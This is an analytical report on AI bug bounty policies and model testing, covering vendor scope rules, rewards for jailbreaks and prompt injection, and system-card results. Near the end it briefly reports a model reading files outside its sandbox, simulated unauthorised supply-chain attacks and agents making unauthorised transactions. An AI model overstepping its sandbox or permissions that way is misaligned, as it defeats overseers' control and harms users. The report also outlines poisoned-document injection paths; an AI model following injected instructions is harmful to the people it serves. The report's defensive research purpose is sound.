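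Five vendors exclude flaws that researchers can't reproduce reliably. Meta, for example, excludes an issue that "cannot consistently be reproduced". This is reasonable for a single odd screenshot, but too strict as a general rule because many attacks on models succeed only some of the time. An employee who sees a few attempts fail may close a report about a real flaw. Vendors could instead ask for the number of successes and attempts, then run enough attempts themselves to check the rate.

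Two vendors, including OpenAI, say that some problems can't be patched directly. That is true of prompt injection, but removing an unnecessary permission can limit the damage without changing the model. A vendor can also benefit from knowing about a flaw it can't yet fix.

Paying the full price for every new jailbreak could become very expensive, since researchers can keep finding variations of the same weakness. HackerOne's guide suggests paying a fixed amount for each forbidden result instead. For example, a program might pay $250 for getting a system to generate an image containing blood. The amount depends on the result and its severity, so a clever new wording doesn't earn more.

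Four vendors accept certain flaws because the risk is low. The code-hosting company GitHub calls this a trade-off between security and usability. Accepting a small risk is reasonable as long as someone reassesses it when the product changes, because a prompt injection that was harmless in a chatbot without tools becomes much more serious once the chatbot can send email.

### Do AI flaws need their own rules?

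Piao and colleagues weigh two views, the first being that existing policies already cover AI flaws. On this view, if an attack leaks customer data, the vendor should pay for the report whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. The counts partly support this view. When vendors describe AI flaws by the security property that an attack would break, such as data access or integrity, 29 of 32 statements put them in scope. The exclusions are mostly for terms like "jailbreak" and for harms that security teams have never handled.

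The researchers add that most vendors appear to agree, since 82% have no rules specific to AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than a third of the sample has no policy at all. Those vendors haven't decided that an existing policy is good enough, and many of the vendors without AI rules may not have thought about the question.

The second view is that AI flaws are different enough to need their own rules. Some vendors already direct AI reports to a separate address, and different staff may have to deal with them. A programmer can correct a missing ownership check in an afternoon, but changing a model's behaviour may require retraining it, and even that might not fix the problem. Anthropic expanded its bounty programme because it believes safeguards will improve with attention. The study is less optimistic and compares the AI industry to software companies that ship insecure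 products and repair them later.

The first view seems right about which flaws vendors should accept, since a policy based on consequences can cover nearly every serious flaw in the shop's assistant. The second seems right about what vendors should write down. A researcher deciding where to spend her time needs to know whether the document store is included, whether she may upload a test document, and how often an attack must succeed to qualify, and general terms rarely answer these questions. Policies that mention AI are also more likely to contain a safe harbour (67%, compared with 18% of the others), probably because companies with mature security teams include both.

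HackerOne's guide gives a fuller idea of what AI-specific rules can add. It tells companies to list every component they want tested, including file upload processors, the code that coordinates the model, and the services that the model can reach. Its sample severity table covers several layers:

| Severity | Example | Sample payment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker changes the retrieved documents so that every user sees false or malicious content | $7,000 |
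| High | A prompt makes the assistant change another user's settings | $5,000 |
| Medium | An attacker retrieves non-public documents without changing them | $1,500 |
| Low | The assistant reveals internal instructions that aren't sensitive | $500 |

It makes sense to put document poisoning in the top row, because one document can affect every customer whose question retrieves it. The guide's asset labels are less helpful. Its "AI Model" type covers language models, integration endpoints and direct links to a model, so a company could list its assistant under that type and leave researchers unsure whether the vector database is in scope.

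Policies also have to cover applications that run on a model rented from another company. If the shop's assistant reveals private information, the cause could be the shop's code or something the model memorised, and an outsider often can't tell which. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports to the model provider or name the provider and link to its policy. Otherwise, each company can assume the other will handle the report.

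### Changes over time, incidents and research

The archived policies contain 205 changes about AI, made by 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025. Of these, 38% expanded the scope or the eligible flaws, and 19% were exclusions. The first change came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI. Changes stayed rare until 2023, when seven companies made them. At least 20 companies did so in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025.

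The study reports that Asana, which makes project-management software, accepted prompt injection in 2020, giving the month as March in one passage and June in another. This date is doubtful because the term "prompt injection" came into use only in September 2022. The archived page was probably newer than its recorded date. The date matters because the researchers use Asana to argue that vendors responded much faster to prompt injection than to model extraction. The delay for extraction is clearer, since academics published the first such attack in 2016 and the first vendors to put it in scope, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023.

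The study also compares the policies with 320 incidents involving the vendors it covers, from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems. Security attacks and weak robustness make up 29%, and privacy breaches 11%. Academic research matches the policies more closely than the incidents do. Of 260 attack papers from four security conferences, more than half concern technical attacks on models, such as adversarial examples, poisoning and extraction.

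This comparison is too rough to show that vendors accept the wrong reports. The database relies largely on news stories and public submissions, which are more likely to cover a racist chatbot than a permission flaw that a company quietly repaired. The papers come from security conferences, which favour security attacks. Many content problems, such as chatbots making things up, are also a bad fit for bounties, because users can already see them and vendors don't need to pay someone to find them. The researchers ask only that vendors track such problems and give people a way to report them.

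The study can't measure how much testing vendors do privately. Ten vendors run private programmes whose scope only invited researchers can read, and others may rely on their own staff or hired testers. A vendor with no public policy could have an excellent penetration test every month, but an outsider who found a flaw would still have nowhere to report it.

### HackerOne's counts

HackerOne publishes much higher numbers. In the year to June 2025, 1,121 of its roughly 1,950 customer programmes, or 57%, had AI in scope or had received a valid AI report. A programme could therefore count without mentioning AI in its rules, although a HackerOne press release says that all 1,121 had AI in scope. The broader count fits the finding that vendors whose policies don't mention AI sometimes accept AI flaws.

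Prompt injection reports rose by 540% in the same year, and valid AI reports overall rose by 210%. Total payments for AI reports rose by 339%, so the average payment per report grew by about 42%. HackerOne doesn't give the number of prompt injection reports, so the increase could have been from 10 to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400.

The tenth edition of HackerOne's report (2026) is based on 92,194 valid reports of all kinds from the year to June 2026, and on two surveys. The number of valid AI reports grew by 222% in two years. The largest increases HackerOne highlights are for system prompt leakage (557%), misinformation (455%) and improper output handling (264%).

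The two editions' figures are hard to combine. If AI reports rose by 210% in the first year and by 222% over both years, they grew by only about 4% in the second, while valid reports of all kinds rose by about 9%. AI reports may have levelled off, or HackerOne may have changed what it counts, since the older edition used an earlier version of OWASP's list without categories for system prompt leakage or misinformation. The programme counts are also hard to reconcile. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), chief executive Kara Sprague says that programmes with AI in scope doubled in two years, but the previous edition reported that its broader count nearly quadrupled in one.

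The growth in system prompt leakage is also weak evidence of growing danger. In HackerOne's guide, a leaked prompt can be a high-severity flaw worth $5,000 or a low-severity one worth $500, depending on what it reveals. The company doesn't specify in its highlights which kind increased.

Reports may skew further towards prompt injection because of what researchers are learning. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 82% of respondents were developing skills in prompt injection, compared with 21% for MCP, the standard that connects models to tools. These are probably percentages of the 58% who said they were learning AI skills, not of everyone surveyed. Only 19% of researchers focused on AI systems, while 96% worked on web applications. A vendor's integrations may therefore get little testing even when they are in scope.

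Some companies have meanwhile closed or reduced their programmes. According to Sprague, submissions to bounty platforms have grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9 times, so the valid share has fallen by about a third. She can't say how much of this is due to AI-written reports. But Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026) reports that Google paused its programme for open-source code in October 2026 because of a surge in automated reports, most of them invalid. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool that many other products depend on, closed its HackerOne programme in January for a similar reason. Both programmes covered the kind of software that makes up the infrastructure layer, where AI vendors' own policies rarely mention AI flaws.

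## How do the largest AI developers reward flaws in the model and in the product?

Most AI vendors don't mention AI flaws in their policies, but several of the largest developers publish detailed rules and reward amounts for them. These developers generally pay for flaws in the product through programmes that anyone can join. For flaws in the model, they pay mainly for the most dangerous jailbreaks, usually through private programmes whose members sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI may pay $100,000 before bonuses for an exceptional security flaw and $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards, but it pays nothing for an ordinary jailbreak.

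OpenAI has three programmes. The Security Bug Bounty covers its products and infrastructure, the Safety Bug Bounty covers harmful behaviour by its agents, and a private programme covers biology jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's security programme

When OpenAI started paying for reports of security flaws in April 2023, rewards ranged from $200 for a minor flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional one. Most of the first awards were between $200 and $300, according to Fortune (2023), though one researcher received $6,500.

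OpenAI's early rules put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had a verifiable security effect on a service in the programme. A jailbreak alone therefore earned nothing, but a prompt that gave access to another user's account could qualify. OpenAI asked people to report safety problems in a model through a feedback form and did not pay for these reports.

The $100,000 maximum dates from March 2025, when OpenAI raised it from $20,000, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). The November 2026 increase mostly applied to less exceptional flaws. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the API can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses.

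The $172,000 in that headline is the old maximum with three new bonuses. Punto Informatico gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, plus a loyalty bonus for regular participants. For the total to reach $171,925, the top loyalty multiplier must also be 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

OpenAI's other example is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is $30,000 before the same three bonuses. Someone with no loyalty bonus who found the flaw in an older feature would get at most $34,500. Both examples are illustrations, not sums OpenAI has paid.

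### The $5,000 award

An award from October 2026 shows how much lower payments were before the change. The security company Parameter reported a flaw that let an attacker read a user's private ChatGPT conversations and act in the user's account if the user opened a shared link. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) confirms that OpenAI paid $5,000. OpenAI received the report on 18 October, raised its priority three days later and had blocked the attack by 26 October. Parameter tested only accounts it controlled and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against real users.

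The developer Simon Willison thought the reward might be low for a flaw with such reach, but it was close to what OpenAI usually pays, judging by the $6,500 in the company's own example of a one-click takeover. The reward was for a product flaw rather than a model flaw, because the fault was in the web page and a component from another supplier.

Parameter may receive more money, because OpenAI promised to recalculate awards from the 30 days before its 2 November announcement and pay any difference. This award must fall within that period. If OpenAI values the flaw at the new maximum for critical flaws, it would owe Parameter another $25,000 before any loyalty bonus.

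Under a policy from November, OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, such as a program that customers install, and not to flaws on its own servers. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and misconfigurations. Anyone who counts OpenAI's CVEs to judge where its products are weak will therefore miss most flaws in its hosted services and all model safety flaws.

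### Hijacked agents and the 50% rule

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened the Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. The first category on its list is indirect prompt injection that takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The programme also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account restrictions.

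The maximum reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The program covers connectors and MCP integrations, which few bounty rules name. Researchers who test MCP must also follow the terms of any other company involved, so they could have OpenAI's permission to test a connection but not that of the company at the other end.

To qualify for a reward from OpenAI, a hijacking attack must work at least 50% of the time. This rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating results that nobody can repeat, and it is more precise than Meta's exclusion of issues that people can't reproduce "consistently". But it excludes attacks that succeed less often and could still do serious harm if they reached many people. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many attempts a researcher must make. In ten attempts, an attack with a true success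 rate of 40% has a 37% chance of working at least five times and appearing to qualify.

OpenAI may move reports between its safety and security programmes, which can greatly change the reward. Someone who reports a hijacked agent leaking a user's email might earn $7,500 under the safety programme. If the same attack also gives someone access beyond their permissions, it belongs in the security programme, which can pay four times as much for a critical flaw.

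Jailbreaks are still out of scope in OpenAI's safety programme, especially those that only produce rude language or facts a search engine would find. The company makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. It used similar reasoning in 2023, when it rejected model problems because they had no direct fix.

### The private biology programme

OpenAI does pay for one type of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a prompt that made the model answer all five of its biology questions. The program covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex.

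In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Researchers apply with their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement. Since 28 July the programme has covered GPT-5.6, with later models to follow. OpenAI promised to tell participants about changes in scope, but outsiders may not learn which of its newest models the programme covers.

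### Anthropic

Anthropic also separates product flaws from model flaws. In May, Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme and directed researchers to its bounty programme on HackerOne. The current Anthropic rules limit that programme to infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, though researchers can report them to a separate email address.

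The text of the rules specifies only two reward amounts, both $100 and both at Anthropic's discretion. One is for a report that leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation, and the other is for a flaw that another company or project fixes with Anthropic's coordination. The rules also exclude dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a software package that a product relies on. Researchers therefore have little financial reason to examine the outside software in Anthropic's infrastructure layer.

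The two companies treat new features in opposite ways. OpenAI adds 30% for flaws in recent features, while Anthropic classes products in beta or research preview as "non-core" for their first month and presumably pays less for flaws in them. Anthropic's rule lets it avoid paying full price for mistakes its own staff would soon have found. But customers may connect a preview product to their email on its first day, so OpenAI's incentive looks better for them.

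Anthropic has paid outside researchers to find model flaws for longer than OpenAI has. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly exaggerated in reporting that no technology company had a formal process to pay for safety flaws in chatbot output, because Anthropic already had an invitation-only programme. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as chemical or biological weapons. It raised this to $25,000 in 2025, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which covers biological threats, now offers up to $35,000.

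Participants apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a version of the model with the same classifiers (filters that guard against harmful requests and answers) as Anthropic's most advanced live model. The amount Anthropic pays depends on how detailed and accurate the forbidden answers are. Participants may say that they took part but may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

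In the summer of 2026, Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its model Fable 5. The Spanish security blog El lado del mal reports in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026) that the grading criteria include how well known a technique is, how easily someone could build it into a tool, and how many abilities it unlocks. According to the blog, the government had banned Fable because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic started the programme when the model returned with stronger safeguards. That would explain why the company now treats these jailbreaks more like security flaws.

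### Google

Google opened a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025, with rewards based on the result of an attack and the importance of the product. An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one, according to SecurityWeek. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either, and up to $10,000 in less important products. Model theft earns up to $5,000, and bonuses can raise the overall maximum to $30,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

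Google's actual payments are a better guide to what a researcher can expect than its maximum rewards. At one live hacking event for AI, researchers submitted 70 valid reports and earned $400,000, an average of about $5,700 per report. The new AI programme paid $350,000 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. That is about 2% of the $17.1 million Google paid for flaws of every kind, though the programme was open for only the last three months of the year.

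According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026), the October pause in Google's open-source programme applies only to reports of product vulnerabilities, so part of the programme is still open.

According to *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports to its main programme that arrive from 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, no sooner than 30 days after it repairs the flaw. The first should appear in early 2027. If the rule extends to AI reports, readers will see which layers contained the flaws that earned the largest rewards. Typical flaws would probably fall below the threshold, since rewards at the live event averaged $5,700.

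### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

The reward for a flaw in one of Microsoft's AI products can be hard to predict. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500 for a prompt injection flaw in its Copilot agent in March 2026, after dismissing the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. The researcher, Aonan Guan, had found similar flaws in agents from Anthropic and Google that also work inside GitHub. All three agents could leak secret access keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Google paid an undisclosed amount and Anthropic paid $100. None of the companies issued a public advisory or a CVE number.

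Anthropic paid only $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It responded in part by changing the documentation, for which its current rules set a reward of $100. If it already applied that rule in November 2025, the reward depended on how Anthropic chose to respond rather than on how much damage an attacker could have done. Researchers can't know that choice in advance, so they risk spending time on integrations for little money.

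In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared how seven developers rewarded flaws in their models. At the time, Meta's programmes accepted only privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data from a model. The institute recorded "None" for xAI and for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu.

Despite that entry, these companies may have accepted reports of ordinary web flaws. The institute was evidently looking only for programmes about models, since it also left out OpenAI's security programme, which had been open for two years. For OpenAI it listed early access for safety researchers, with no payments announced. OpenAI has since opened two programmes that pay for reports of safety problems, and xAI and the Chinese developers may also have changed their rules.

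### 0DIN buys flaws across vendors

A researcher whose report doesn't fit a developer's rules can sometimes sell it to 0DIN, a Mozilla bounty programme that buys reports of flaws in other companies' models and applications. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists models from 14 named companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. None of the 14 is Chinese, but the list also has a category for other models.

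0DIN pays $15,000 for disclosure of a model's weights and $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary ("guardrail") jailbreak. It pays nothing for jailbreaks on certain subjects in certain models, such as getting drug recipes out of Claude. It also lists $100 for extracting a system prompt, but marks that category as not applicable for every model in scope.

For applications, 0DIN pays according to what an attacker could do through prompt injection. The part of 0DIN's *Program Scope* on applications offers:

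- $1,000 to $5,000 for reading data without permission
- $2,500 to $7,500 for changing or deleting data
- $5,000 to $15,000 for running commands or code

If an attack affects only the model's output, 0DIN treats it as a model flaw and pays less. A jailbreak that can delete a user's files could earn several times as much as one that can't, even if the two are worded similarly. Only eight applications are in scope, most of them coding tools and browsers, and prompt injection isn't eligible for the version of Gemini in Google Workspace.

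### What the prices show

| Layer | Flaw | Buyer | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Universal jailbreak in biology | OpenAI (private) | $50,000 |
| Model | Universal jailbreak in biology | Anthropic (private) | $35,000 |
| Model | Disclosure of weights | 0DIN | $15,000 |
| Model | Model theft | Google | $5,000 |
| Model | Guardrail jailbreak | 0DIN | $1,000 |
| Application | Attack that changes a victim's account or data | Google | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
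| Application | Running commands through an AI application | 0DIN | $15,000 |
| Application | Hijacked agent, including through MCP | OpenAI | $7,500 |
| Application or infrastructure | Exceptional security flaw | OpenAI | $100,000, or $171,925 with bonuses |
| Application or data | Theft of sensitive data | Google | $15,000 |
| Data | Harmful content in what a model reads or produces | 0DIN | $5,000 |

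The reward for a type of flaw shows how much a company values one more report of it. OpenAI offers almost seven times as much for a biology jailbreak as for a hijacked agent, probably because it considers the jailbreak much more dangerous. It may also expect to pay for very few of them. A company might raise a reward because it has become more worried about the flaw, or because researchers stopped finding it at the old price.

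The price of a flaw can differ greatly from the value of what it puts at risk. A leading model's weights are worth far more than $15,000, but 0DIN doesn't own the models and wouldn't bear the loss. Google does own its models and still pays only $5,000 for model theft, perhaps because it expects most reports to show partial copying. Prices also reflect how hard a flaw is to find. Google pays up to $1.5 million for a way to take lasting control of a Pixel phone without any action by its owner, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* (2026). That is 50 times the maximum for an AI flaw, but the ratio doesn't measure how important Google considers its phones relative to its AI products.

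The table also doesn't show how many hours anyone spends on each layer. Bounties pay only for success, so a researcher has to consider the odds. Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak takes 200 hours and has a 5% chance of success. At $50,000, the expected pay is $12.50 an hour. A $5,000 web flaw that takes 20 hours, with a 50% chance of success, pays $125 an hour on average. Many researchers would choose the web flaw, even though its bounty is a tenth as large.

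Companies could publish how many hours they spend testing each layer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) says Anthropic reported before the release that more than 1,000 hours of testing, about six months of full-time work for one person, had produced no universal jailbreak. That figure covers only the safeguards around the model, and a narrower jailbreak can still be serious. But a similar figure for connectors or document stores would reveal far more about neglect than reward amounts do.

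### Four reports about the support assistant

Suppose a researcher finds one flaw in each of the four layers of the online shop's support assistant and reports them to the model's developer, then to 0DIN.

| Report | If the developer is OpenAI | If the developer is Anthropic | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: the assistant gives a customer a recipe for napalm | Unpaid, as an ordinary jailbreak | Unpaid, as an ordinary jailbreak | Perhaps $500 to $1,000 |
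| Application: one customer can open another's conversation | Unpaid, because the code is the shop's | Unpaid, because the code is the shop's | Unpaid, because the shop's assistant isn't in scope |
| Data: a supplier's manual makes the assistant send customers to a fake payment page | Unpaid, because the assistant isn't an OpenAI product | Unpaid, because the assistant isn't an Anthropic product | Perhaps $5,000, if it shows a general weakness in the model |
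| Infrastructure: an unpatched model server exposes customers' prompts | Up to $30,000 if critical, more if exceptional | Payable, depending on severity | Unpaid |

The developers would clearly pay only for the infrastructure flaw, because the server belongs to them. Even that payment could depend on timing. Anthropic has one rule that it decides case by case on publicly known flaws whose patch is less than seven days old, and another that it doesn't reward widely publicised flaws until the patch is 30 days old. A researcher who reports such a flaw 15 days after the patch can't be sure which rule applies.

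OpenAI would pay for similar application and data flaws in its own products. The $5,000 award was for exposed conversations in ChatGPT. If a shop employee gave the poisoned manual to a ChatGPT agent and the agent leaked her files, the researcher could earn up to $7,500, as long as the attack worked at least half the time. OpenAI pays nothing for the same attack on the shop's assistant, because the shop chose the documents, wrote the import script and decided who could upload files.

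The shop would have to pay for those reports itself. HackerOne's sample rates suggest $7,000 for reporting a document that gives every user false or malicious content. If the shop has no programme and doesn't publish a contact address, the researcher may earn something from 0DIN for the manual, but the shop may never hear about the conversations its customers can read.

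## Does testing of the model cover the model as it is deployed?

Testing of the model only partly covers the model as it is deployed. Developers test a new model extensively before release, and some of their tests include the safeguards in their own products. But they can't test the documents, tools and access rules that a customer adds, and even a small addition can change how the model behaves. In Anthropic's tests, one model gave harmful help about 11 times as often through the bare API as in the company's chat product, which has a system prompt.

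### What developers report

Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Two came out in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's strongest public model at the time. Both companies have since released newer versions.

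| Kind of test | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 94.67% harmless responses through the API, 99.53% in the chat product | Refusal rates for known jailbreaks and for attackers that adapt over several messages |
| Indirect prompt injection | 1.0% chance of success within 15 attempts on an outside benchmark; 56.87% of attempts by the strongest coding attacker | 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts on the same benchmark; 0.21% of attempts in OpenAI's own tests |
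| Leakage of training data | No heading in the contents list | A description of how OpenAI filters out personal information |
| Theft of weights | No heading in the contents list | A description of encryption and access controls |

To test refusals, Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. It graded the answers strictly, so a reply that discouraged drug use but gave practical details could count as a failure. OpenAI chose prompts that its earlier models had failed on. As a result, neither company's figures estimate how often an ordinary customer will get a harmful answer. OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests without its production filters, and acknowledges that these tests measure only one layer of its protection.

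The outside benchmark for prompt injection comes from Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tests and runs public attack competitions. It built the benchmark with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks try to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or spend money. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon resisted all of them, while 0.7% succeeded against its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

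Those results are good, but they are for a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic warns that such benchmarks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks and still fail against new ones. Its highest figure, 56.87%, comes from an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, an advantage a real attacker would rarely have. The shop's true risk presumably lies between 0.1%, the benchmark's result for a single attempt, and 57%, which is too wide a range to plan around. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a live product.

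Leakage and theft are measured much less. Filtering personal information out of training data should reduce leaks, but a customer can't tell from a description of the filtering how often the finished model repeats a stranger's phone number. Encrypting the weights makes theft harder, but a simulated break-in would be better evidence that the encryption and access controls work. Companies may run such tests privately and have good reasons not to publish the details.

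OpenAI does publish figures for a related kind of theft, adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's outputs without permission. The model's hidden reasoning is especially valuable for this. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. These figures don't cover theft of the weights or memorised training data.

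### What outside testers add

Government institutes and independent evaluators also test some models before release. AISI, the evaluator METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). AISI and the security company Irregular evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

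Much of this work concerns what a model could do to other people's systems. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This finding is important, but an online shop can't use it to determine whether an outsider could hijack its assistant.

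The public also learns little from some government reviews. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that GPT-6 Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had requested no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. A customer can't conclude much from that without knowing what the officials tested.

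Outside testers can still find problems that developers miss. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent cases of its models going beyond the limits of a test. In one, Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it).

### How deployment changes the results

Anthropic's refusal tests show the effect of a system prompt. Fable 5.1 gave harmful help in 5.33% of cases through the API without a system prompt. The rate was 0.47% in the chat product, where Anthropic's system prompt includes safety instructions.

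The ranking of models changed too. Fable 5.1 had the worst result of the five Claude models in the API test, but in the chat product it was practically tied for the best of four. A company that chose a model by its API result could therefore pick the wrong one for its product. Refusals of harmless requests also rose slightly, from zero to 0.34%.

Instructions can matter even more for agents. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, and counted unwanted outcomes. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting.

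| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy greatly reduced unauthorised transactions by the older model. Even without the policy, the newer model behaves better than the older one, and it gains less from the policy. The policy did not reduce the newer model's data leaks. OpenAI's users get the policy by default, but a company that builds its own agent should check whether the agent's instructions contain an equivalent.

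A setting can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts when the model reasoned before acting ("thinking") and in 3.57% when it didn't. A shop that switches thinking off to save money could make attacks on its assistant about 20 times as likely to succeed. In earlier tests by Gray Swan, a change in the API's defaults mistakenly left thinking on in runs that were meant to have it off.

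A deployed system sometimes answers with a different model from the one the request was sent to. When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as risky cybersecurity work, they can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the strongest attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. A tester who looked only at the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself would have reported a success rate of 0%, when the rate for the whole system was 57%.

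This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, since the filters may have sent the most dangerous attacks to another model and left it the easy ones. Either way, customers use the combined system. Fable 5.2 still hands blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, though Help Net Security reports that such blocks fell by about 60% in early testing.

Product safeguards can also reduce the risk. Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, check tool results for injected instructions. They cut the strongest coding attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. That attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, so someone who can keep trying would probably get through.

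Test results are specific to a model's version as well as its configuration. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI adjusted how readily GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests after noticing that its resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. According to his *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR evaluated an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version makes sense when checking for dangerous abilities, but is less useful for predicting how the final model will treat a hostile document.

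The same version of a model may have different protections depending on who hosts it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI is still working to give models hosted by its partners the same defences against distillation as its own tools. Test results for OpenAI's own products therefore may not apply to an OpenAI model used through a partner's cloud.

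### The support assistant

Suppose the online shop rents GPT-6 Astra for its support assistant after reading that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections. Each thing the shop adds to the model makes that figure less informative about the assistant.

The shop's system prompt contains rules that OpenAI has never seen, such as a limit on refunds. In OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions, the model put the developer's instructions above the user's 99.99% of the time, which gives some reason to expect it to follow these rules. But if the prompt says that staff may approve larger refunds and doesn't explain how to recognise staff, a customer who claims to work for the shop might get one without any conflict between instructions. A better model might not help, because the fault is in the prompt.

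The retrieved documents contain text from outsiders. OpenAI's result suggests that the model will usually ignore hidden instructions in a supplier's manual. That result can't show whether the supplier is able to upload such a manual, or whether the vector database returns internal documents to customers.

SRLabs argues that the customer-record tool's permissions limit what a successful attack can do. Prompt injection succeeds against the model equally often whether the tool can only read the logged-in customer's orders or can edit anyone's. A product with restricted permissions can therefore be safer than one with too many, even if its model is less resistant to injection.

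Fine-tuning changes the model itself. If the shop trains it further on old support conversations to teach it the shop's tone, the published refusal and injection rates were measured on a model the shop no longer uses. The new training data also contains customers' names and addresses, which the model could leak, and OpenAI could not have tested for this. The shop can test for it with canary insertion, since it now controls some of the training data.

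A useful test of the assistant would combine these parts. The testers could put a harmless marked instruction in a manual, upload it as a supplier would, and then ask ordinary customer questions. They would record whether the document got into the database, whether the search returned it, whether the model followed the instruction and whether the code allowed the resulting action. If the attack failed, they could see at which step. An attack that only the model stopped may succeed after the next model update.

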